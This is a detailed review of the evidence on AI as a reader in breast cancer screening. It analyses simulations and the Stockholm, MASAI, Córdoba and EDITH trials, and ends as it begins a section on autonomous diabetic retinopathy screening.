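The gain in interval cancers depends on the simulated arbitrator. At the lower threshold, the AI alone flagged 139 interval cancers and the pair recalled 130 after arbitration, so the arbitrator can have dismissed only a minority of the AI's correct flags. The arbitrator's accuracy was based on images that a human had already found suspicious, and images flagged only by the AI probably look less convincing. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used real readers as arbitrators, and the share of interval cancers marked for recall fell from 32.4% to 8.8%.

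Some simulations recall every woman whom either the human or the AI flags. van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an independent second reader*, combined one reader with the AI on 42,236 Dutch mammograms, 580 of which came from women diagnosed with cancer within about four years. Recalls rose from 1,244 with two human readers to 2,112 with one reader and the AI. *AI strengthens population breast screening* gives the sensitivities as 51.7% for two humans and 60.2% for the human and the AI, a difference of 49 cancers, or about 18 additional recalls per additional cancer. The combination also missed 9 of the 291 cancers that Dutch screening had found. The researchers conclude that the programme would need an effective arbitration process.

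Allegretto reports in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* that the researchers also argue the additional cancers were not overdiagnosed, because doctors later diagnosed them anyway. This is a good argument for the 29 interval cancers, since such cancers are usually found through symptoms. It is weaker for the 38 diagnosed later still, since a later screening round may have found some that would never have caused harm.

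Which reader the AI replaces also matters. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) ran a second AI product, made by Lunit, on the Danish images. Replacing the first reader made no clear difference to accuracy. Replacing the second reader, who was usually more experienced, lowered sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 fewer cancers detected among 249,402 examinations. Sensitivity was highest when the AI cleared or recalled half of the women by itself and left the other half to two human readers, but Danish guidelines do not allow AI to replace both readers.

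### What the pooled results add

A meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues pooled six studies in which AI replaced one reader, five of them simulations. Detection was 0.98 times that of double reading (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.05), and recalls were 1.12 times as high (0.90 to 1.39). The averages suggest little change, but they combine studies with very different assumptions. In a German simulation that recalled a woman if either reader flagged her, the recall rate rose from 13.4% to 25.5%. In Sharma and colleagues' simulation, the rate stayed at 2.8%.

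The detection figure is also biased against the AI. For the Danish study, the meta-analysis counts only screen-detected cancers, 1,425 against 1,479, and leaves out the 100 additional interval cancers. This way of counting could partly explain a ratio just below 1 even if the AI were an excellent reader.

Results for arbitration are more consistent in direction, though not in size. In the simulations that had an arbitration stage and reported a change in arbitrations, the number rose by 32% to 305%. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader may simply move work from reading to arbitration. They favour triage, which reduced recalls by 11% in their pooled results and cut initial readings by 44% to 70% in all but one of the studies that tested it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the triage studies set their thresholds to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity.

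The meta-analysis includes neither the Dutch study nor the one by Kelly and colleagues because its literature search ended in January 2024. It also predates ARIES, a simulation of more than 306,000 British screening cases. *AI integration in breast screening across diverse groups* (2025) reports that AI workflows in ARIES performed at least as well as double reading on clinical measures, with less work and fewer recalls.

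### Excluded images and developers' own studies

Simulations leave out the images that the AI cannot read. Kelly and colleagues excluded 7.2% of their sample, including women with breast implants and examinations with more or fewer than the standard four views, though some exclusions had other causes. The Danish study of the Lunit system excluded 8.3%, mostly because the software did not support the image type. The accuracy results therefore do not apply to the excluded women.

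Researchers also need to know what happened to each woman after screening. Kelly and colleagues replaced most women who had no follow-up screen with women who did, and acknowledge that this may have excluded some who struggle to attend for social or economic reasons. Because local records of interval cancers can be incomplete, they added known cases until the sample from each service matched that service's reported rate. This makes the mix of cancers more realistic, but the sample no longer represents everyone who attended.

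Setting thresholds on the test images can make AI look better in a simulation than it would in real use. Both Danish studies did this, but a programme starting to use the software could not. Sossavi and colleagues describe the Transpara thresholds as fixed on outside data, but Elhakim and colleagues state that the thresholds came from the study sample. In the British study, where the researchers set thresholds on separate, earlier images, the AI flagged 6.3% of women screened on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those screened on a newer Hologic model.

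Developers have produced some of the most favourable evidence. Google made the system that Kelly and colleagues tested, and Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* presents the study as Google's work with NHS partners. Elhakim and colleagues describe the system in Sharma and colleagues' study as an in-house product. The Danish hospital researchers, who tested other companies' software, reported more modest results. Their programme, thresholds and follow-up period also differed, so the contrast does not show that developer involvement caused the better figures, but it makes independent tests of the same products more valuable.

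All of these studies also reuse decisions by readers who expected another person to read the same image. A radiologist who knows the only other reader is an AI might recall more women out of caution, or fewer out of trust in the software, and the archived decisions cannot show either effect.

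## Prospective studies that read the same mammograms both ways

Researchers running a simulation on stored mammograms have to assume what would have happened to a woman whom only the AI flagged, but in a prospective paired study they can find out. The AI reads each new mammogram alongside the usual two radiologists, and a flag from any of the three sends the images to arbitration. The researchers record who flagged what, so they can work out afterwards which cancers each combination of readers would have found. For example, a cancer counts for "first radiologist plus AI" if at least one of those two flagged it and tests then confirmed it. Every combination is assessed on the same women, so a run of unusually difficult cases affects all combinations alike. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so they can still catch a cancer the AI misses.

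### Replacing one radiologist in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of this kind called ScreenTrustCAD. It included 55,581 women screened at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm between April 2021 and June 2022. Eleven radiologists, with a median of 17 years' experience, read the mammograms without seeing each other's verdicts or the AI's. The AI was Insight MMG, made by the Korean company Lunit, which partly funded the trial. The researchers fixed its threshold beforehand, using 6,625 older examinations, so the AI did not have the advantage it had in the Danish simulations, where the threshold came from the test images themselves. Two radiologists arbitrated every flagged image and could see the AI's score and marks as they did so.

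| | Two radiologists | First radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| Invasive cancers found | 195 | 200 | 187 | 206 |

Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have produced a net gain of 11 cancers, with 19 more women diagnosed at screening and 8 others missed. All three readers together found 269 cancers. The two radiologists found 250 of these, missing 19 that only the AI found. The first radiologist and the AI found 261, missing 8 that only the second radiologist found. In all 19 cases found only by the AI, it had marked the spot where the biopsy later confirmed cancer.

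The net gain from replacing one reader was 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women in Stockholm, much smaller than the 1.6 per 1,000 (191 cancers among 115,973 women) in the British simulation by Kelly and colleagues. Differences in software, screening intervals and follow-up explain some of the gap. The simulation also credited the AI with every cancer it flagged, whether or not arbitrators would have recalled the woman.

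The first radiologist and the AI flagged 21% more women than the two radiologists did, yet 4% fewer women were recalled. This is because replacing the second radiologist with the AI removed 160 recalls, of which 8 led to a cancer diagnosis, and added only 87, of which 19 did. For every 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 arbitrations, so an arbitration would have to take as long as 64 readings to cancel the saving. There were no extra recall visits here, whereas in the Norwegian calculation they could have used up the time saved.

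That low recall rate may not hold in a programme that has actually removed a radiologist. Arbitrators recalled only 4.6% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and they knew that two colleagues had found nothing in those images. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the arbitrators more likely to dismiss the flags, so that the trial underestimated how many cancers the AI can find. That seems right, but knowing the colleagues' findings must also have led arbitrators to recall fewer women without cancer. With only one human reader, arbitrators would know of only one negative reading and might recall more women, both with and without cancer. The trial also doesn't show how radiologists read when their only partner is an AI, since each of the eleven knew that another radiologist would see the same images.

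The figures for AI alone depend even more on the radiologists and arbitrators. AI alone would have led to 47% fewer recalls than two radiologists. But both radiologists had cleared 1,898 of the 3,162 women the AI flagged, and arbitrators dismissed nearly all of those 1,898 flags. If no radiologist had read the images first, the arbitrators would not have known which women both radiologists had cleared. AI alone also found 8 fewer invasive cancers than the two radiologists, but only 4 fewer cancers overall.

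Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the hospital, which has used AI in place of one radiologist since June 2023, is now looking into using AI alone. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. When they pooled three randomised and paired trials, detection with AI was 1.13 times the standard rate, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55, which is compatible with either a substantial loss or a large gain.

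### How large a loss the trial would have accepted

ScreenTrustCAD was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 15% of the cancers that two radiologists found. They found 250, so the margin was about 37 cancers, or one for every 1,500 women screened.

Dembrower and colleagues took the figure from earlier research in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. The reasoning is that screening programmes already tolerate differences of that size. But those differences are between individual readers, and the trial compared pairs. The partner catches some of what a weaker reader misses, so replacing a strong reader with a weak one lowers the pair's sensitivity by less than 15%.

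The margin is so lenient that having no second reader at all could have been found non-inferior to double reading. In the large English study of double reading, the second reader contributed 8.9% of the cancers found. If the Stockholm hospital had removed its second radiologist without a replacement and lost the same share of its 250 cancers, it would have missed 22. With the trial's statistical method, the worse end of the interval would have been a loss of about 12%, which is inside the margin.

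The result would have passed a stricter test. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), so a meaningful fall in the total is unlikely. For AI alone, the interval was 0.93 to 1.04, and the lower end corresponds to 17 fewer cancers than the two radiologists found.

It is less certain that the AI pair is better. Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023) quotes the principal investigator, Fredrik Strand, as calling the improvement statistically validated, and the trial's test for superiority was significant. But the two pairs differed on only 27 cancers, with 19 found only by the AI pair and 8 found only by the two radiologists. If each of the 27 had been equally likely to be found by the AI or by the second radiologist, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20.

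### Cancers that no reader flagged

All three readers cleared 49,579 of the women, who then had no further tests. Any cancers among them are missing from every column of the table. The researchers can therefore say which combination found more cancers, but cannot calculate any combination's sensitivity.

 

The trial counted only cancers diagnosed within three months of the mammogram. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, radiologists' sensitivity fell from 93% with 12 months of follow-up to 54% with 36. At the Norwegian rate of 1.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women, about 105 would have appeared in the Stockholm group before the next screening visit. That is four times the 27 cancers on which the two pairs differed.

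Waiting for those interval cancers solves only part of the problem. A woman whose cancer only the AI flagged was treated straight away. With two radiologists and no AI, she would have received a normal result, and her cancer might have caused symptoms a year later, been found at the next screen or never harmed her. Because the cancer was found and treated, nobody can observe which. Interval cancers among women whom all three readers cleared count equally against every combination of readers. A paired study therefore can't show whether replacing the second reader raises or lowers the interval cancer rate, and separate groups of women are needed to find out.

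Follow-up could still show how many women developed cancer after the arbitrators dismissed their flags, 1,811 of which came from the AI alone. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up, which ended in May 2024 for the last participants. In March 2025 AuntMinnie reported that the analysis was still to come, and the team does not appear to have published it by December 2026.

### Adding AI and keeping both radiologists

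The last column of the Stockholm table shows the AI as a third reader, and two smaller studies used it that way in practice. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, six German sites sent every examination with the top Transpara score of 10 to arbitration, as well as those a radiologist had flagged. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues withheld the AI's result until the human readers had reached a final decision, then showed a panel of senior readers the images that only the AI had flagged for recall. Unlike the Stockholm figures, the Aberdeen figures for double reading are therefore free of any influence from the AI.

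| | Stockholm | Germany | Aberdeen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55,581 | 15,356 | 10,889 |
| Cancers found by two human readers | 250 | 105 | 106 |
| Extra cancers found through the AI | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| Extra arbitrations | 1,898 | 861 | 1,345 |
| Extra recalls | 87 | 149 | 55 |

Finding each extra cancer required roughly 90 to 120 extra arbitrations. It also required about 5 extra recalls in Stockholm and Aberdeen, and 15 in Germany. The number of extra cancers found per 1,000 women ranged from 0.3 in Stockholm to 1.0 in Aberdeen. Ng, Oberije and colleagues, some of whom worked for the software's developer, reported 0.7 to 1.6 in Hungary in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023). For 4 of the 11 extra cancers found in Aberdeen, the images had already been through arbitration once, so the AI led people to reconsider a suspicion that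 a colleague had raised.

Using AI as a third reader adds work, so it does not ease the shortage of radiologists. But because two people still read the mammograms, a study can identify cancers the AI misses. In Germany the AI failed to flag 13 of the 115 cancers. Eight scored 9, just below the threshold. In another case the AI gave the top score because of a finding in the other breast. The remaining four scored 2, 2, 6 and 7, and three of those were triple-negative, a type that lacks the receptors many breast cancer drugs target and tends to grow quickly.

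The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a slower-growing type, so some might never have caused harm. Of the 12 triple-negative cancers, the AI flagged 8 and an average radiologist 10. These cancers are too few to show that the AI finds more mild cancers but misses more dangerous ones.

The German researchers also calculated that one radiologist and the AI would have found 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers, against 105 for two radiologists. By the formula for joint misses, most of this gain came from the AI missing fewer cancers than a radiologist, and less of it from the AI missing different ones. An average radiologist missed 27 cancers and two radiologists together missed 10, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 between their misses. The AI missed 13, and it and a radiologist together missed 4 or 5, which implies a correlation of about 0.1. The AI pair would have missed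 about 6 if the correlation had been the same as for two radiologists. Both correlations are lower than the earlier estimates of 0.5, partly because the count leaves out cancers that all three readers missed.

De Vries and colleagues combined the live third reading with a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both judged an image normal. The combination would have found 10.4% more cancers with almost no change in recalls. Human readings would have fallen by 31% if one person reviewed each of the AI's extra flags, but by only 19% if three did. The simulated replacement on its own missed none of the 106 cancers that routine reading had found, though by the rule of three the true loss could still be nearly 3%.

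Running the software live also exposed a fault that would not have occurred in a study of archived mammograms. The images of 4,992 women never reached the AI because a computer session timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity.

### Clearing images with no reader in Córdoba

A Spanish trial, published by Elías-Cabot and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, went further and tested rule-out. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes it in detail. The screening unit in Córdoba examined 31,301 women, 17,333 with ordinary mammograms and 13,968 with tomosynthesis, and assessed each examination in two ways. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. Under the AI strategy, Transpara cleared every examination that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

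The AI cleared 19,917 examinations, which cut the number of readings by 63.6%. The number of cancers detected rose from 198 to 228, or from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The trial allowed recalls to rise by up to 5% in relative terms, but they rose by 14.8%, so the trial failed on that measure. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* states that recalls were non-inferior, which does not fit those figures.

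Almost all the change came from ordinary mammograms, where the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled an additional 1.3% of women. With tomosynthesis, detection and recalls stayed about the same while readings fell by 65.5%.

The overall gain combines the effects of two steps that a programme could adopt separately, letting the AI clear some images and having radiologists read the rest with its help. Clearing an image can only lose cancers, so all the extra detections came from the images that radiologists read with AI support. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and missed 24 that standard reading found. Radiologists had read 13 of those 24 with AI support. The AI had cleared the other 11, so no person would have looked at them under the AI strategy. The women were still diagnosed in this study because two radiologists read every image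 anyway.

Eleven cancers among 19,917 cleared examinations is about one in 1,800. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 3,600. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations. If standard reading found cancer in the women who had tomosynthesis at the trial's average rate, it found about 88 cancers, and the AI cleared roughly one in ten of them. That is considerably worse than the 2.7% of screen-detected cancers that a similar cut in reading would have missed in a Norwegian archive study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, described in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026).

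The German third-reader study used a closely related version of the same software, so its scores can also be used to check Córdoba's rule. Clearing every mammogram scored 1 to 7 would have kept human readers from seeing four of the 115 German cancers, including the three low-scoring triple-negative ones.

Rule-out also affects cancers that radiologists currently miss. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, clearing the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations would have cleared 34.5% of interval cancers. Two radiologists had already missed these cancers, so clearing them would not increase the number missed. But radiologists could not find them by getting better at reading the remaining images.

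## Randomised trials in breast screening

Unlike a paired study, a randomised trial assigns women by chance to separate groups, and each woman gets only the result of her group's way of reading. The groups start with about the same number of hidden cancers, so if one way of reading misses more of them, more interval cancers should appear in that group.

Randomised trials give noisier comparisons because their groups contain different women. In Stockholm, where every combination of readers assessed the same 55,581 women, the confidence interval for the ratio of cancers found ran from 1.00 to 1.09. The interval was wider in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with almost twice as many women, running from 1.09 to 1.51.

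### How MASAI divided the reading

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomised 105,934 women aged 40 to 80 at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that a computer assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, and neither she nor the radiographer knew which. The radiologists did know, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

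In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first's assessment. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that Transpara scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start but looked at the images before turning on any AI marks. They had instructions to recall women with the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

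Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI scores, expecting that low scores would lead them to recall fewer healthy women and high scores would lead them to overlook fewer cancers.

### More cancers from fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. The interval cancer figures in the last row come from the trial's final paper, which gives them as rates.

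| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cases discussed at consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, readings fell by 44% and cancers found rose by 29%, or 1.4 per 1,000 women. The AI group had 83 more recalls, but only seven more women without cancer were recalled. The researchers counted readings but did not time them. At the Norwegian median of 25 seconds per reading, the 48,444 readings avoided would have taken about 336 hours. The 83 extra recall visits would use up about a quarter of that time if each took an hour.

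In MASAI, the number of consensus cases barely changed. Only a radiologist could refer a woman to consensus, so the AI's false alarms usually led only to a second look by a radiologist. In Stockholm, replacing a radiologist with AI increased arbitrations by 21%, because the AI's verdict could also send a woman to arbitration.

The AI scores help explain why removing the second reader from most examinations did so little harm. Lång and colleagues reported 244 screen-detected cancers among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Of these, 208 were in examinations with a score of 10, which two radiologists read. Single readers found the other 36, among 36,815 women. If a second reader would have contributed about 11% of the cancers a pair finds, as in the Dutch and Norwegian data, single reading missed about four cancers that a pair would have found.

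### Interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate over at least two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

This 12% fall is not statistically significant. If the AI had no effect on interval cancers, chance would produce a difference at least this large about four times in ten. The best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, but the data are compatible with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more. The news text in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12% as an established reduction.

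The trial did establish non-inferiority. Its margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers than in the control group, or about 35 more per 100,000 women, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 18%. By the usual formula, which reproduces the published interval, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past 20%. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the trial would not have shown non-inferiority. The AI group therefore needed visibly fewer interval cancers than the control group for the researchers to conclude that it was not much worse. This margin was far harder to meet than the Stockholm margin, which single reading might have met.

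The AI group also had fewer of the more worrying interval cancers. It had 38 that were larger than 20 mm or otherwise advanced, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 that were not luminal A, the subtype with the best outlook, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. Even the larger gap could arise by chance about one time in seven.

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was calculated as screen-detected cancers divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, giving 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. This measure rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been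 78.4%. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra detections alone, and the value of that part depends on whether those cancers needed to be found.

### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

A woman whose cancer would never have harmed her is overdiagnosed, and she has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy or drugs, that she did not need. Nobody can tell which women were overdiagnosed, because doctors treat the cancers they find and so cannot see which would have stayed harmless.

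By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 65 more cancers in MASAI's AI group than in the control group. Some of that difference may be due to chance in how women were assigned to the groups. The rest must be cancers that women in the control group also have and will either discover later or never notice. The types of cancer offer some clues about which. The table uses the counts from Hernström and colleagues and leaves out a few cancers without a grade. Higher-grade cancers look more abnormal under the microscope and tend to grow faster.

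| Cancers found at screening | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, low grade | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, intermediate grade | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, high grade | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Invasive, grade I | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 | 10 |
| Invasive, grade III | 35 | 29 | 6 |

Hernström and colleagues emphasise the first row. Low-grade cancer in situ is the classic candidate for overdiagnosis, and the AI group had no more of it than the control group. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, compared with 6 in the control group, and most of its additional small invasive tumours measured 11 to 20 mm. It therefore seems unlikely that all the extra cancers were harmless.

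But the largest increase by far was in grade I invasive cancers, the slowest-growing invasive kind. The increases in these and in intermediate-grade cancers in situ account for 42 of the 76 extra detections. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) argues that the additional cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because they were mostly small, invasive and free of spread to the lymph nodes. That inference is weak, because an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would usually also be small and would not have spread. The number of cancers at stage 2 or above was about the same in both groups (73 and 76), as expected at a first AI-supported screen under either explanation.

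The modest fall in interval cancers doesn't settle the matter either. In the British simulation by Kelly and colleagues, only 84 of the 282 later-diagnosed cancers that the AI had flagged were interval cancers, and the rest were found at the next screening round. At that proportion, MASAI's 76 extra detections would have prevented about 23 interval cancers. The observed difference was 11, and chance could easily explain the gap between the two figures.

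The next screening round is more informative about whether the extra cancers were found early or overdiagnosed. Lång and colleagues point out that a more sensitive method finds a backlog of cancers the first time it is used, after which detection should level off. If the extra cancers were found early, the control group should catch up. This comparison works only if the control group's mammograms are still read without AI. If the programme gives everyone AI at the next visit, it will find overdiagnosed cancers in the control group too, and the gap will close even if the original extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

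### What MASAI tested

MASAI is only indirect evidence for replacing the second reader. It tested triage combined with AI marks, and a radiologist read every image. Two radiologists read the examinations that contained 85% of the screen-detected cancers in the first report. If AI replaced the second reader, only one person would read those examinations, and the programme would rely on arbitrators to accept the AI's flags when that person saw nothing.

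The result supports having one radiologist read examinations that the AI scores as less suspicious, but not leaving them unread. Among the first 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, the single radiologist found six cancers, about one per 5,000 women. Three of the six had scores of 1, 2 and 3, which were confident errors by the AI.

Against the general trend, screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group (31) than in the control group (40). These cancers grow in thin strands that can be hard to see on a mammogram. With so few cases, the ratio between the groups could be anywhere from 0.48 to 1.23. Hernström and colleagues mention that lobular cancers might get lower AI scores, but note that an earlier study of stored images does not support this. The difference may well be due to chance. Even a trial of 106,000 women had too few cases to settle the question, although lobular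 tumours made up 18% of the invasive cancers found in the control group.

All the evidence comes from one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and they recalled about 2% of women, half the English rate. Ciurescu and colleagues list a randomised replication in a second health system among the research priorities.

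### Trials in Norway and the United States

Norway is running two randomised trials that separate two parts of MASAI's method: using AI to decide how many radiologists read each examination, and showing them the AI's results. AIMS 1 began recruiting in November 2024, with a target of about 140,000 women, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*. One radiologist reads the examinations that the AI scores from 1 to 7, and two read the rest. The radiologists do not see the AI's results until a consensus meeting. AIMS 2, planned for about 40,000 women, is closer to MASAI. Only high-risk examinations get two readers, and the radiologists see the AI's results from the start. If detection rises in AIMS 2 but not in AIMS 1, showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks probably accounts for much of MASAI's gain.

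According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway (AIMS Norway)*, radiologists in the first trial will not know whether a colleague is also reading the image, so they cannot become more careful or anxious from knowing they are the only reader. This makes the comparison cleaner, but less like a programme in which they would know. The AI also scores the control group's images, with the results hidden until the end. The researchers can then count the cancers in low-scoring examinations that only one of the two radiologists saw.

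That count will be small. At Norwegian rates, about 70,000 women in the control group would have about 440 screen-detected cancers, of which perhaps 12 would score 1 to 7. A second reader might be the only one to notice one or two of them. The trial mainly tests for non-inferiority in the number of screen-detected cancers, and losing one or two would not affect the result.

The American PRISM trial tests AI as support for a single reader rather than as a replacement for a second, because American mammograms normally have only one reader. In UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence in breast*, the investigators explain that each mammogram is randomly assigned to be read by a radiologist alone or with AI support, and that the radiologist always makes the decision. The registry entry *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance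 From Artificial Intelligence* lists a target of 400,000 examinations and a start date of October 2025, with the main results due after March 2028. PRISM can show whether AI makes a single reader better, but it cannot compare that reader with two human readers because it has no such group.

### EDITH

The British trial EDITH, short for Early Detection using Information Technology in Health, tests the replacement itself. Recruitment began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua by 张 (2026), *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), sets a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. EDITH randomises clinic days, so all women screened at a centre on the same day have their images read in the same way. There are three groups of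 about 220,000:

- Two people read each mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it and the AI acts as the second reader.
- The AI sorts mammograms first. One person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood, knowing the AI's result. A very high score always leads to arbitration.

Human arbitrators settle disagreements in every group. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This can only refer to decisions that reach arbitration or a second human reader, because when one human reader and the AI both find nothing, only one person has looked at the image.

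The researchers randomly assign one AI product to each centre. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in February 2025 that the trial would use five products. At the start, the AI runs briefly alongside two human readers so that staff can check that it works as expected. This should expose faults like the one Kelly and colleagues encountered in London, where old thresholds made the AI flag far too many women.

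Women whose images the AI cannot read get two human readers but stay in the group they were randomly assigned to, whereas the simulations excluded them. Including these women dilutes any effect of the AI, but the result is what a screening programme would get.

EDITH has a stricter test for AI than MASAI had. Each AI group has to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. At the detection rate in the large English study of double reading, about 8.8 per 1,000, the uncertainty in the difference would be roughly half a cancer per 1,000 either way, and somewhat more once the researchers allow for the grouping by clinic day. If the AI second reader repeats its Stockholm performance, a gain of 0.2 per 1,000, it will fail this test. The same data would still show that replacing the human second reader with AI probably loses very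 few cancers, which may be enough for a programme short of readers.

EDITH's recall limit is also strict. In MASAI, the AI group had 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 women than the control group. With an English recall rate of about 4%, EDITH's estimate would be uncertain by at least one recall per 1,000 in either direction, so the trial would probably fail to meet its limit if recalls rose as much as they did in MASAI.

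The main analysis will not include interval cancers, which the researchers will report only in a final analysis, after every woman has had a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment will take three years, so the interval cancer results will come in late 2032 at the earliest. The NHS may therefore have to decide on AI knowing how many extra cancers the AI finds but not whether it reduces interval cancers. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for radiologists.

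### Which rare harms EDITH could detect

If interval cancers occur at the rate in the British simulation, each group in EDITH would have about 640, seven or eight times as many as each group in MASAI. The trial could then detect a rise or fall in the rate of somewhat more than 10%, which is enough to reveal a general loss of sensitivity. It could still miss a true reduction of 12%, MASAI's best estimate.

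A blind spot for one type of cancer is much harder to detect. In the earlier example, the AI always misses a type that makes up 2% of cancers, and each human reader misses it half the time. Each group would have about 50 such cancers. Two human readers would miss about 13, and one human with the AI would miss about 25. The 12 or so extra misses would not be detectable in the total, since two groups of this size could differ by 70 interval cancers by chance. If the researchers compared that type separately, the difference would be borderline statistically significant. If only one of five AI products had the fault, it would cause two or three extra misses in each of the two AI groups.

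The EDITH researchers could also find such a fault towards the end of the trial, when they will run the participating companies' systems on its stored mammograms to compare their accuracy by type of machine and group of women. If this covered all 660,000 women and their later cancers, about 150 of the cancers would be of the imagined type, and the faulty system would flag none of them. The researchers would notice only if they sorted the cancers by that type, so the type would have to be one that pathologists record or that somebody already suspects.

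## Trials of autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening

In every group of the EDITH trial, at least one person reads each mammogram. American diabetic eye screening has not required a human reader since April 2018, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR. This software, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina and issues the result itself. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

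### From photograph to result

A clinic worker, who needs no experience of eye photography, takes two photographs of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the middle of the macula. The worker sends the four images to a server, where an algorithm checks within seconds whether they cover the right area and are sharp and well exposed. If they fail, the worker tries again. After three failed attempts, the worker widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times.

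Once the images pass, separate detectors look for signs of retinopathy: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), bleeding, and fatty deposits called exudates. Another algorithm combines their outputs to determine whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy. This category includes patients with either level 35 or higher on the ETDRS scale, the standard research scale of severity, or macular oedema, a swelling that threatens central vision.

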